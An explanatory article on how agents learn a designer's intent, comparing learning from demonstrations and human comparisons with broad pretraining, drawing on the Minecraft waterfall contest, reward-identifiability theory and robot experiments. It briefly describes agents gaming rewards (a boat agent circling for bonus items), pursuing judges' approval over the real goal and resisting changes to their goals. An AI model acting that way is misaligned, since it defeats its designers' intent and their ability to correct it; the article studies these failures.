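# Learning a designer's intent: task by task, or from broad pretraining

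## Two ways to tell an agent what is wanted

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them step by step, such as a game player, a robot controller or a chatbot that can operate a computer. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into its next action. The standard way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes a reward function that scores each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy until the total score is high. This suits Go, where the rules determine who has won. No such rule exists for much of what people want from agents, so the designer has to convey the goal by other means.

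In task-specific learning, people demonstrate the task or give feedback on attempts at it, and a training algorithm uses those data to build the agent or a reward for it. In broad pretraining, a developer trains one model on large and varied data before anyone has specified the task. The designer then states the goal in words or adjusts the model slightly.

### The waterfall task

A task in the video game Minecraft, where players move through a landscape of blocks and build with them, shows why a reward function can be infeasible to write. The agent must create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, set this task for BASALT, a contest for agents that learn from people. In the version documented by the MineRL software, the agent starts in steep hills with a bucket of water, a pickaxe, a shovel and twenty blocks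 of cobblestone, and has 6,000 steps, about five minutes of play. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ends the episode counts as its picture.

People then judge the attempt. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the contest, reproduces the form that judges filled in after watching two players side by side. The judges marked whether each player had created a waterfall and ended the video looking at it. They then picked which player moved more efficiently, which chose the better location, which took the better picture, which seemed more human-like and, finally, which was better overall.

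A programmer could try to turn those questions into a formula. A reward for emptying the bucket is easy to write, but an agent could collect it by pouring water onto flat ground. A reward for falling water in the frame would also go to an agent that walked up to a natural waterfall, or stood right up against one, and nobody has a formula for "scenic". An organiser explained in the discussion under *basalt a benchmark for learning from human feedback* that the rules also forbid participants from reading the state of the world out of the game, so any hand-written reward has to work from the pixels on the screen.

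Writing a reward function may still be possible. A critic in the same discussion could imagine solving the waterfall task without any machine learning, given a massive amount of work. The organiser replied with a bet that anyone willing to do that work would finish sooner by building a system that learns from demonstrations. A fuzzy task, then, is one that people can judge but for which nobody can, in practice, write a correct reward function or automatic test.

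Shah and colleagues argue that training algorithms go wrong by treating the reward function as the full definition of good behaviour in every situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wants. In their example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle forever collecting bonus items, scoring highly without ever finishing the race. Designer intent, meaning what the person setting the task wants, also includes things that person never said. Someone who asks an assistant to buy a diamond necklace may not have noticed that the purchase would leave too little for the rent, and a good human assistant would point this out before paying.

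### Learning the task from demonstrations and comparisons

In the task-specific approach, the designer starts by collecting demonstrations. For the waterfall task, contractors and a few of the organisers recorded 4,230 videos, totalling 97 hours. Milani and colleagues report an average length of 84 seconds. The recording software saved the screen image and the player's key presses and mouse movements twenty times a second.

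The simplest use of such data is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. If s_t is the screen at step t and a_t the action the person took, the algorithm adjusts the policy π to minimise

−Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t),

which means giving high probability to what the person did. No reward appears anywhere. Every step also counts the same. An 84-second demonstration has about 1,680 steps, and only a few of them pour the water, so a policy can predict nearly all the actions well and still miss the one that makes the waterfall. Mistakes in the recordings carry over too: some contractors finished their waterfall and then stared at it for three minutes until time ran out. And once the policy drifts into a view that no demonstrator met, the recordings offer little guidance. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations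 met in use and those in training.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would score well, then trains a policy to earn that reward. In principle the inferred reward still applies in situations the recordings don't cover, although many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry that used a variant called IQ-Learn. It learns a single function that estimates how much future reward each action leads to, from which both the reward and the policy can be derived.

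Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. Comparisons require only somebody who can recognise a better attempt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method most later work builds on. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and marks one as better, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare. The algorithm then fits a reward model, a learned function r that scores behaviour and stands in for the person's judgement. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for estimating scores from paired choices:

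P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)).

Here r(a) is the sum of the model's scores over clip a. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also include a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every clip changes no prediction. The fitted model can therefore rank two bad waterfalls without indicating that both are bad.

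The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning with r in place of a hand-written reward. In the 2017 method, all the steps run at the same time. The policy produces new behaviour, people compare clips of it, and the algorithm refits r to all the comparisons so far. The clips last one or two seconds, which is enough to judge how a simulated robot moves. A waterfall picture depends on where the episode ends, so a judge would presumably need to see much more of the episode.

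### Pretraining first, then stating the goal

The broad route starts with pretraining, before anyone specifies a task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term foundation model for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. During pretraining, the model typically receives part of a text, image or recording, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the rest. This is attractive for fuzzy tasks because such data already reflects a great deal of human taste, for example in the many photographs of waterfalls that people have captioned.

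The designer can then write the task down. Prompting means stating the goal in the model's input, with or without examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompting, which gives only an instruction, from one-shot prompting, which adds one example, and few-shot prompting, which adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for that model. The paper compares these with finetuning, which it describes as further training on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Few-shot prompting is harder with video. One waterfall demonstration at full frame rate is 1,680 images, so a designer who wants to show examples in the prompt has to drop most of the frames or use a model with a very long input.

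A prompt leaves the weights alone. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, put the difference in terms of where the new data sit. Data in the prompt live in a temporary state that the frozen model computes afresh; remove the prompt and the model is as it was. Finetuning writes the data into the weights, where they stay. Both kinds of memory obey the same equation. The average improvement in the model's predictions, measured in bits, equals

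information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair means correcting the model's general expectations about what outputs look like. Even examples with no information about the question can do this, so an example in a prompt can help by showing the format of an answer without conveying anything about the goal. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one its memory would allow.

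Light finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a small amount of data for the new goal. Designers often pair it with a technique that also keeps the change to the model small. In low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the pretrained weight matrix W stays frozen and the algorithm trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA.

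If W has 12,288 rows and columns, as in GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold only about 98,000 trainable numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model, and subtracting BA later restores it. LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters and the memory needed, but it does not by itself reduce the number of examples a designer has to collect.

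Prompting and changing the weights overlap. *Context distillation*, which *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) reviews, finetunes a model on the outputs it gives when prompted, so that the prompt can be removed. *Learning without training* (2025) treats the examples in a prompt as an implicit change to the weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) studies weight updates that replace examples. The two methods still differ in practice for the designer, because a prompt is easy to inspect and withdraw, while a weight change persists into every later use until someone undoes it.

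### Mixtures of the two

Few working systems rely only on task-by-task instruction or only on broad pretraining. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) train an agent to play a console game using the same stages that developers use for chatbots. They pretrain the agent by imitation on 9,875 hours of recorded play, finetune it on 300 selected demonstrations, fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons of its attempts, and train the agent on that reward. The reward model starts from the agent's own network, so both the policy and the reward model build on the pretraining. The experimenters wrote a rule to make the comparisons, which keeps human error out of the experiment but also makes the task less fuzzy than one like building a waterfall.

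Other mixtures use less of the pretrained model. The example code in BEDD trains a policy to imitate the waterfall demonstrations and uses VPT, a large model pretrained on Minecraft video, to encode the screen. A 2022 contest entry used VPT's encodings to find the demonstration scene nearest to the current one and copied what the expert did there. A designer can also train the policy on the specific task and have a pretrained image-and-text model, prompted with the task description, compare the videos instead of a human. The agent is then trained to satisfy that model's judgments, including any mistaken ones about scenery.

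So a useful description of a system specifies which part came from broad data, which part came from data on this task, and how much of each kind of data there was. The labels "pretrained" and "trained on feedback" are not very informative without those details.

### What a comparison has to measure

The first thing to compare is how much human data each approach needs, meaning the demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and instructions that people supply for the task at hand. A designer who tries ten prompts, watches the resulting videos and keeps the best has also used human feedback, though no dataset records it. Fuzzy tasks also need people to judge the finished agent, whichever approach produced it. In BEDD, the 682 paired judgements of waterfall videos took 56 hours.

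The second criterion is how the agent behaves under misspecification, a mismatch between the intent and the reward, instruction or data given, or between real people and the model of how they give feedback. The contractors who stared at their waterfalls are one example. Shah and colleagues describe another, in which a BASALT team ran short of time and generated its preference labels by rule, ranking human clips above agent clips and later clips above earlier ones. A prompt can be just as faulty, through omission or error. The test is whether the agent reproduces the fault, falls back on something sensible from its other training, or asks for clarification.

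Whether the agent keeps the designer's intent is a separate question, because it can fail to do so even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. The test is whether the designer would approve of its behaviour in new situations and after heavy training on an imperfect reward, including on points the designer never stated. Paid judges only approximate the designer's judgement. The contest's organisers concede that evaluators may neglect things the organisers care about. They accept this because participants are competing for the evaluators' votes, but a designer who has to live with the agent cannot accept it so easily.

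In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute the mixed findings of earlier studies to loose set-ups. They say a fair comparison needs a precisely specified task, the same training and test data, the best settings for each method, and a measure that means the same thing for both. They equalise data but not compute, because finetuning uses a lot of compute once, during training, while a long prompt uses a lot every time the model runs. They also use artificial languages, so that no model can have seen the test material in pretraining. Tests in Minecraft can't guarantee this. BEDD fixes the test worlds, forbids changes to the game and requires human judges, but the organisers released its demonstrations to contestants in 2022, and a model pretrained later may have seen them.

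BASALT let participants use pretrained models that were public before the contest began, without counting the pretraining against them. That is reasonable for a designer choosing between existing tools, but a developer deciding whether to build the broad model has to count it. If pretraining takes C hours of human data, and each task then needs b hours where a specialist model would need s, the broad model uses less data in total once the number of tasks exceeds C / (s − b). With invented figures of 10,000 hours for pretraining, 100 for a specialist and 5 for an adapted model, that happens at the 106th task. This calculation treats an hour of play that someone recorded in passing as equal to an hour of paid demonstration, which overstates how much work pretraining requires of people.

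### Knowing the goal and being able to reach it

An agent that fails to make a waterfall may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal but be unable to climb the hill. The cloning baseline in the BASALT proposal walks towards waterfalls but does not usually create one. Its designers suspect this is because the pouring action is rare in the data. Someone who saw only the video could just as well conclude that the agent had learned the goal "find a waterfall".

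In the game that Jelley and colleagues use, players start on a small island and leave it by one of three launch pads, and the experimenters want the agent to take a particular one. An agent that reliably reaches a different pad can navigate but has the wrong goal. If an agent reaches no pad, we can't tell what its goal was, because it may have got lost. The waterfall task has no such clear outcomes, but a designer can still test an agent's understanding of the goal separately from its ability. Asking a model which of two finished videos better fits the description tests its understanding without requiring it to climb. To test ability, the designer can set an objective that a program can check, such as reaching a marked hilltop, so that the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

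Overall ratings combine an agent's ability with its understanding of what is wanted, and broad pretraining can improve either. A pretrained agent may score higher only because it moves better. A more capable agent can also do more harm if it has the wrong goal. In the contest's house-building task, where agents must not damage the village, Milani and colleagues expect an agent that presses keys at random to score badly on every question except the one about harm.

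## Theory: what demonstrations and feedback can and cannot reveal

The BASALT contractors who stared at their finished waterfalls may have wanted to look at them for as long as possible, but more likely they were waiting for the time to run out. The recordings fit both goals, and so would another hundred recordings of people standing still. Theorists have worked out how common such ambiguities are, and what might resolve them when more data cannot.

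### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) traces the problem to one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule for choosing among the rewards that fit excludes the zero reward, but it adds no information about the demonstrator.

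Other misleading rewards are harder to spot. In potential shaping, someone gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount rate, a number slightly below 1 that makes each later step count for a little less. If Φ is 50 on hilltops and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains nearly 50 points for climbing a hill and loses 50 for leaving it. Over a whole path the additions cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting point, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A designer who inspected this reward might think the agent loved hilltops, yet it would behave exactly as before.

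Chance creates a more dangerous ambiguity. Suppose that pouring water from a ledge makes a clean waterfall half the time and floods the village the other half. One reward gives 10 points for the waterfall and 0 for the flood, and another does the reverse. Pouring is worth 5 points on average under both, so a demonstrator who maximises average reward makes the same choice either way. But if the game changed so that nine pours in ten caused a flood, pouring would be worth an average of 1 point under the first reward and 9 under the second.

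Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, the inferred reward may give that action any value and still fit the old data. The proof relies on letting the reward vary with the action's outcome. This ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the situation and the action.

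They also worked out what each kind of data leaves open, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person who supplies it.

| Data | What stays open about the reward | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Nearly everything except which actions are best | Yes |
| Demonstrations by someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and trade-offs between chance outcomes | Yes |
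| Comparisons of clips, with more errors on close calls | Only the reward for events that cannot happen | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips, with no errors | How much better one clip is than another | Not where outcomes involve chance |

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. If people choose the better clip 95 per cent of the time in one pair and only 55 per cent of the time in another, the error rates show how large each difference is. A perfect judge gives only the order. If an agent learns only that a scenic waterfall is better than a plain one, and a plain one is better than none, it can't work out whether the better view is worth risking a fall.

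The result for comparisons with errors relies on assumptions that favour the method. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same number of points to every clip doesn't change the probabilities of the judges' choices. But adding a point to every step favours longer clips, so comparisons between clips of different lengths can reveal the addition. The theorem even allows judges to compare a single step with no behaviour at all, which would be an unnatural comparison to ask a contractor to make.

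Much of the ambiguity is therefore harmless while the agent stays in the environment where it learned. When it moves to a new one, another type of feedback from the original environment may add little, because most types leave similar ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead. This is a theoretical argument for breadth, but it concerns varied evidence about one goal, whereas pretraining data mixes the goals of millions of people.

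### Separating goals from mistakes

The results so far assume that the algorithm knows how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward R together with a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. An observer sees only the policy

π = p(R)

and has to recover both parts. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, if only one that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Observation alone can't rule out that the contractors hated waterfalls and were extremely bad at avoiding them. Watching them in more environments doesn't help, because the same strange planner can account for whatever they do there too. Nor can an agent that optimises one of the matching rewards rule out a large loss, which could be at least half of the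 worst loss possible.

Machine learning usually copes with this kind of excess by favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They then define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. It follows that

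(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who competently pursues R behaves identically to a person who wants the opposite of R but perversely works against that goal. The two descriptions differ in length by little more than a pair of minus signs, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

A preference for short explanations may even favour absurd answers over the truth. One very short explanation gives a point for whatever the person did and nothing for anything else, which implies that the person never makes mistakes. A realistic explanation has to include every bias, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they'll pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it, and their theorems assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. A specially built language could make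 the true explanation the shortest, but building it would require already knowing the true explanation.

They conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions: beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which it can't derive from behaviour. People must share such assumptions, since they so often agree about what someone else was trying to do. A designer can write in a few by hand, but pretraining on human writing might supply many more, because people constantly describe one another's aims and errors. But writing is also behaviour, so treating those descriptions as mostly sincere and correct is itself a normative assumption, though a reasonable one and much richer than a preference for short programs.

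### When the model of the person is wrong

In practice, designers choose a simple model of people and accept that it is wrong. Some algorithms assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. Others use Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action a in situation s is proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q is the total future reward available after that action and β is how reliably the person picks the best one. Real people are impatient, misjudge the controls and get bored.

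In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied which modeling errors leave the inferred reward usable. The optimality model tolerates none. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward has the right best policies as long as people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes. It ranks all policies correctly only if people follow the Boltzmann formula, though the assumed value of β can be wrong. The full ranking matters when the agent can't reach the best policy. Neither model tolerates an error in the discount rate or in how actions change the world.

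This analysis treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where one ranking reverses the other. If the discount rate or the model of the environment is wrong by any amount, however small, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, a distance they describe as very large. They had presumed in the earlier analysis that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward, but this result shows that it does not always do so.

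Potential shaping explains how a tiny error becomes a large one. Suppose the demonstrator's discount rate is 0.99 and the algorithm assumes 0.98. A shaping term built for 0.99 has no effect on what the demonstrator does. At 0.98 it no longer cancels, and each step leaves over

(0.99 − 0.98) Φ(s′).

If Φ is 1,000 on hilltops, every step there adds 10 points, perhaps enough to outweigh the waterfall. Reducing the error to 0.001 doesn't solve the problem, because Φ could be 10,000. The behaviour fits the reward with or without the term, so no single inferred reward can be close to both.

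Small errors in the observed behaviour can have even worse effects, leaving the inferred reward at a distance of nearly 1 from the true one. A person who very slightly prefers waterfalls to still water acts almost exactly like one with the reverse preference, so a little noise can reverse the inferred preference. The distance measure counts this as a maximal error because it ignores the strength of the preference, which might matter to a designer. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict, and that some of the counterexamples may vanish if the algorithm considers only a limited set of rewards that includes the true one.

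Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too have a bad case. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a joystick, a demonstrator can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a squared error in the reward's parameters of more than half the maximum. But to get this result they have to place the demonstrator's bias on exactly the actions that ended up in the dataset, and they consider that unlikely in practice. Under milder assumptions they prove that

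average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average model error.

The model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly the model predicts the person's actions, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. For illustration, if c = 2 and the model error is 0.1, the squared reward error is at most 0.1. Halving the model error halves this limit, so psychology research that improves the model would help.

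The bound requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes more attractive as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition but find that many natural biases satisfy it. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and real players, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

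Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes only one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They also object that two rewards can have almost equal parameters but opposite rankings. Both objections are sound, but neither is a reason to dismiss the experiments. The most likely explanation is that reward inference often works when the set of candidate rewards is small and sensible, and that the demonstrations don't guarantee such a set.

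### How many demonstrations a prior is worth

A prior, meaning what the agent believes before it sees any data on the task, can narrow the candidates. Bayes' rule gives the exchange rate between a prior and demonstrations. Take two possible goals, the intended "make a waterfall and photograph it" and the rival "find a waterfall and photograph it", and suppose each demonstration is twice as likely under the intended goal. If the demonstrations are independent,

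odds after n demonstrations = prior odds × 2ⁿ.

Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. If each demonstration doubles the odds in favour of the intended goal, an agent that starts at even odds needs five, because four bring it only to 16 to 1 and the fifth brings it to 32 to 1. An agent that starts at 9 to 1 in favour needs two, three fewer than from even odds, to reach 36 to 1. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 against needs eleven, six more than from even odds, to reach about 21 to 1.

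These numbers are small because each demonstration doubles the odds. Even with a prior of one in a million, 25 such demonstrations are enough. The prior matters when the data can't distinguish between goals. If no recording includes a village, then "make a waterfall" and "make a waterfall without flooding anyone" predict the recordings equally well. More demonstrations of this kind leave the odds unchanged, so the prior determines which goal is inferred. Experimenters deliberately build such ambiguous training data to find out which goal a model adopts.

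A wrong model of the person can be worse still, because the data can then favour the wrong goal. Suppose the algorithm doesn't account for boredom, so it treats each recording of a contractor staring at water as twice as likely under the goal "look at water for as long as possible" as under the intended goal. Ten recordings would turn odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the intended goal into about 10 to 1 against. This mistake is easier to make if the algorithm counts ten recordings by the same bored contractor as independent evidence.

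### Learning a prior from other tasks

A designer can try to learn a useful prior from earlier tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an algorithm called MandRIL. It searches for starting parameters θ from which a reward function can adapt to a new task after a few demonstrations. For each training task, the algorithm splits the demonstrations into two groups. It adapts the reward to one group with a step of gradient descent,

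φ = θ − α ∇L(θ),

where L measures how badly the reward explains those demonstrations and α sets the size of the step. It then checks how well the adapted reward φ explains the other group, and changes θ to improve that result across all the tasks. The starting point itself doesn't need to be good at any of them.

Taking only a few steps from θ keeps the new reward close to it, which acts like a prior centred on θ. This correspondence is exact for simple linear models and a rough approximation for deep networks. The same reasoning suggests why light finetuning of a pretrained model can work with little data, and why the finetuned model can inherit the original's mistakes.

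Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where an agent had to reach a target or carry an object from one place to another. They trained on 1,004 tasks and then gave the algorithm five demonstrations of each new one. On new carrying tasks in familiar houses, the agent succeeded 52.3 per cent of the time, against 42.4 per cent when the reward learned each task from scratch and 0.4 per cent with behavioural cloning. On the easier navigation tasks, MandRIL scored 90.7 per cent and learning from scratch 87.9. In houses it had never seen, its lead on carrying tasks was 56.3 to 48.1. (The overall score of 77.3 per cent for familiar houses doesn't fit these parts. The other methods' results imply an even mix of the two task types, which would give about 72.)

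Without the five demonstrations, the same reward function succeeded on only 6 per cent of the carrying tasks, so the prior helped by making the demonstrations more useful, not by already containing the goal. In a separate set of two-dimensional navigation tasks, learning from scratch caught up once the designer supplied 20 or more demonstrations, as one would expect from the Bayesian arithmetic.

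Xu and colleagues also trained one reward to do well on average across the earlier tasks and then finetuned it. This ordinary pretraining did worse than no pretraining, scoring 37.3 per cent on the carrying tasks in familiar houses. An average of many goals is presumably a poor starting point when one task's target is another's obstacle. The experiment is small by current standards and involves no language, so it provides little evidence about a model that can read which task it faces. But it does show that experience of many tasks is not automatically a good prior over what people want. MandRIL also assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones and that demonstrators follow its formula for noisy behaviour, so it does not face the errors described in the previous section.

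### A stated reward as evidence

An agent can also treat a designer's written reward or instruction as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers usually choose a reward that works in the training situations they have in mind, without thinking about others. The agent should therefore infer which true goals would have led the designer to choose that reward for those situations.

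*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out the central assumption that a designer is likely to choose a stated reward if it produces behaviour that scores well on the true reward in the training environment. Suppose a designer rewards falling water and tests the agent only in empty hills. Someone who cares about villages and someone who doesn't would both be happy with the result, so the stated reward doesn't reveal which goal the designer has. An agent that took the reward literally would be willing to flood a village, because the reward doesn't mention villages. An agent using inverse reward design would remain uncertain, so when a village appears, it can plan cautiously and pour the water somewhere acceptable under both goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this kind of planning can reduce the side effects of badly specified rewards.

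The method has to assume which alternatives the designer considered, and Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that getting this wrong can be catastrophic. It also has to assume that the designer tested the reward sensibly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise treats the stated reward as an approximation of an unknown true one, but assumes that, given the true reward, the approximation doesn't depend on the environment. Under that assumption, an agent can't infer from the training environments what the designer overlooked.

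A prompt can be read the same way. Whoever wrote "Make a waterfall" was probably picturing an empty hillside. The inference still needs a prior under which village-friendly goals are common, and a pretrained language model could get one from the text about floods and neighbours it was trained on. Whether the model would act on that knowledge is disputed.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

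In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that language models had already made human values easier to specify than some researchers expected. Barnett mainly argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are known for arguing that it is very hard to make a powerful AI do what people want. In a 2017 talk, Soares said that *Fantasia* was "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, referring to the scene in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

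Barnett separates two problems in such stories: specifying a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and making the machine pursue it. On the first problem, Barnett points to GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, which usually did what users meant and could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an ordinary person. It also answered users' questions, and a designer could use those answers as the scoring function. This makes it more useful than a machine that understands people but lies or stays silent. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the second problem has been solved.

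Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent system could obviously predict what people approve of, and that the difficulty had always been getting the system to prefer it. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because a goal with many necessary details can go wrong in more ways than a simple one if the process that gives a system its goals is unreliable.

A commenter summarised Barnett's view in terms that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. According to the summary, a very short instruction can now point to something close to human values, because a program can call GPT and ask it what is good. The sharpest objection was that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask what is good is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A good answer is that a model, unlike a stranger, can score millions of attempts while an agent trains. But this makes the model's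 answers a training target, and heavy optimisation may find outcomes that the model rates highly but people would not approve of.

Those who doubt that knowledge leads to good conduct also argue that good values depend on accurate feedback from people in a way that general ability does not. Almost any task, even a badly designed one, rewards an agent for predicting and planning well, and the agent can learn from its mistakes. If it pours its bucket too early, it sees no waterfall and can try again. But if it has learned to want the judges' approval rather than a good waterfall, nothing in the game will correct that, because the want isn't a mistaken prediction. The agent will also judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has.

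The best answer is that pretraining on human writing teaches more than general competence. The text is full of people caring about others, arguing over what is right and changing their minds, and a model that learns to continue it learns to produce that conduct as well as describe it. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them, and what evidence would distinguish the two. Another granted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but thought the important question was whether the caring is robust, which depends on whether it generalises correctly, whether other aims compete with it, and whether it survives much stronger optimisation.

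Barnett has the better case on specification. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that agreeing on what other people meant requires assumptions that neither behaviour nor simplicity can supply, and a model that agrees with people in ordinary cases has acquired something that serves the same purpose. But this doesn't establish that the model will pursue the goals it can identify. Task-specific learning has the same gap, since a policy trained on an excellent reward model can still learn a different goal that happened to score well. Researchers can at least test for this gap. If a model gives waterfall videos a lower rating when they show a flooded village, but floods a village when it plays even though it could have poured the water elsewhere, then it could identify the goal and did not pursue it.

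## Robot and game experiments: how many demonstrations pretraining saves

If pretraining gives an agent a useful prior, it should help most when the designer has given only a few demonstrations, and less as more are added. MandRIL's results in small simulated worlds roughly fit that pattern. Robotics researchers have since made the comparison on physical robot arms, with models pretrained on hundreds of tasks. Success is easy to judge in most of these tasks, such as putting a ball in a basket, so the experiments are well suited to counting how many demonstrations an agent needs.

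### Finetuned generalists against specialists

The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. The team pretrained a generalist policy by imitation on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. About 545 of those hours were the team's own, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from public datasets. For each test task, the team finetuned the generalist on that task's demonstrations and trained a specialist with the same architecture on those demonstrations alone. The architecture includes CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions, so even the specialists had some help from broad data, and the comparison measures what robot pretraining adds to that.

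Robot trials are noisy, and an evaluator who hopes for one result can easily set up a scene in a way that favours it. To prevent this, the evaluators reset each scene by matching the camera view to a picture of the intended starting position, then ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which. The team ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. In total, they ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

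Sixteen of the simulated tasks also appeared in the pretraining data. In normal conditions, the finetuned generalist was significantly better than the specialist on only 3 of them. When the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, the generalist was significantly better on 10. It was significantly worse on one task in each condition. So for familiar tasks, pretraining mainly improved robustness to distribution shift.

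Pretraining saved demonstrations on harder tasks that were new to the generalist, such as coring and slicing an apple or fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. Few attempts at these succeeded completely, so the team also counted how many steps each attempt completed. By that measure, the finetuned generalist got significantly further than the specialist on four of five real tasks. On five long simulated tasks, it needed less than 30 per cent of the demonstrations to match the specialist. On one real task, setting a breakfast tray, the generalist finetuned on 15 per cent of the demonstrations, about 34, beat a specialist trained on all 229.

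Without finetuning, the generalist had only a written instruction to specify the task. On average, it did about as well as the specialists on the 16 simulated tasks it had been trained on. It beat them on 3 tasks and lost on 4 under one set of conditions, and beat them on 4 and lost on 2 under the other. On real robots, it did worse than the specialists in normal conditions and at an unfamiliar robot station, and matched them only when the team changed the objects.

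The generalist's failures often came from doing the wrong task. When told to put a kiwi in the centre of the table, it often picked up something else, while the specialist reached for the kiwi but fumbled it. The specialist was trained on only one task, so it could hardly choose the wrong one. The Toyota team attributes the generalist's mistakes partly to its small text encoder and reports promising early signs from larger ones. If that is right, finetuning helps partly by showing the model which task to do, and a model that followed instructions better could get that information from the prompt.

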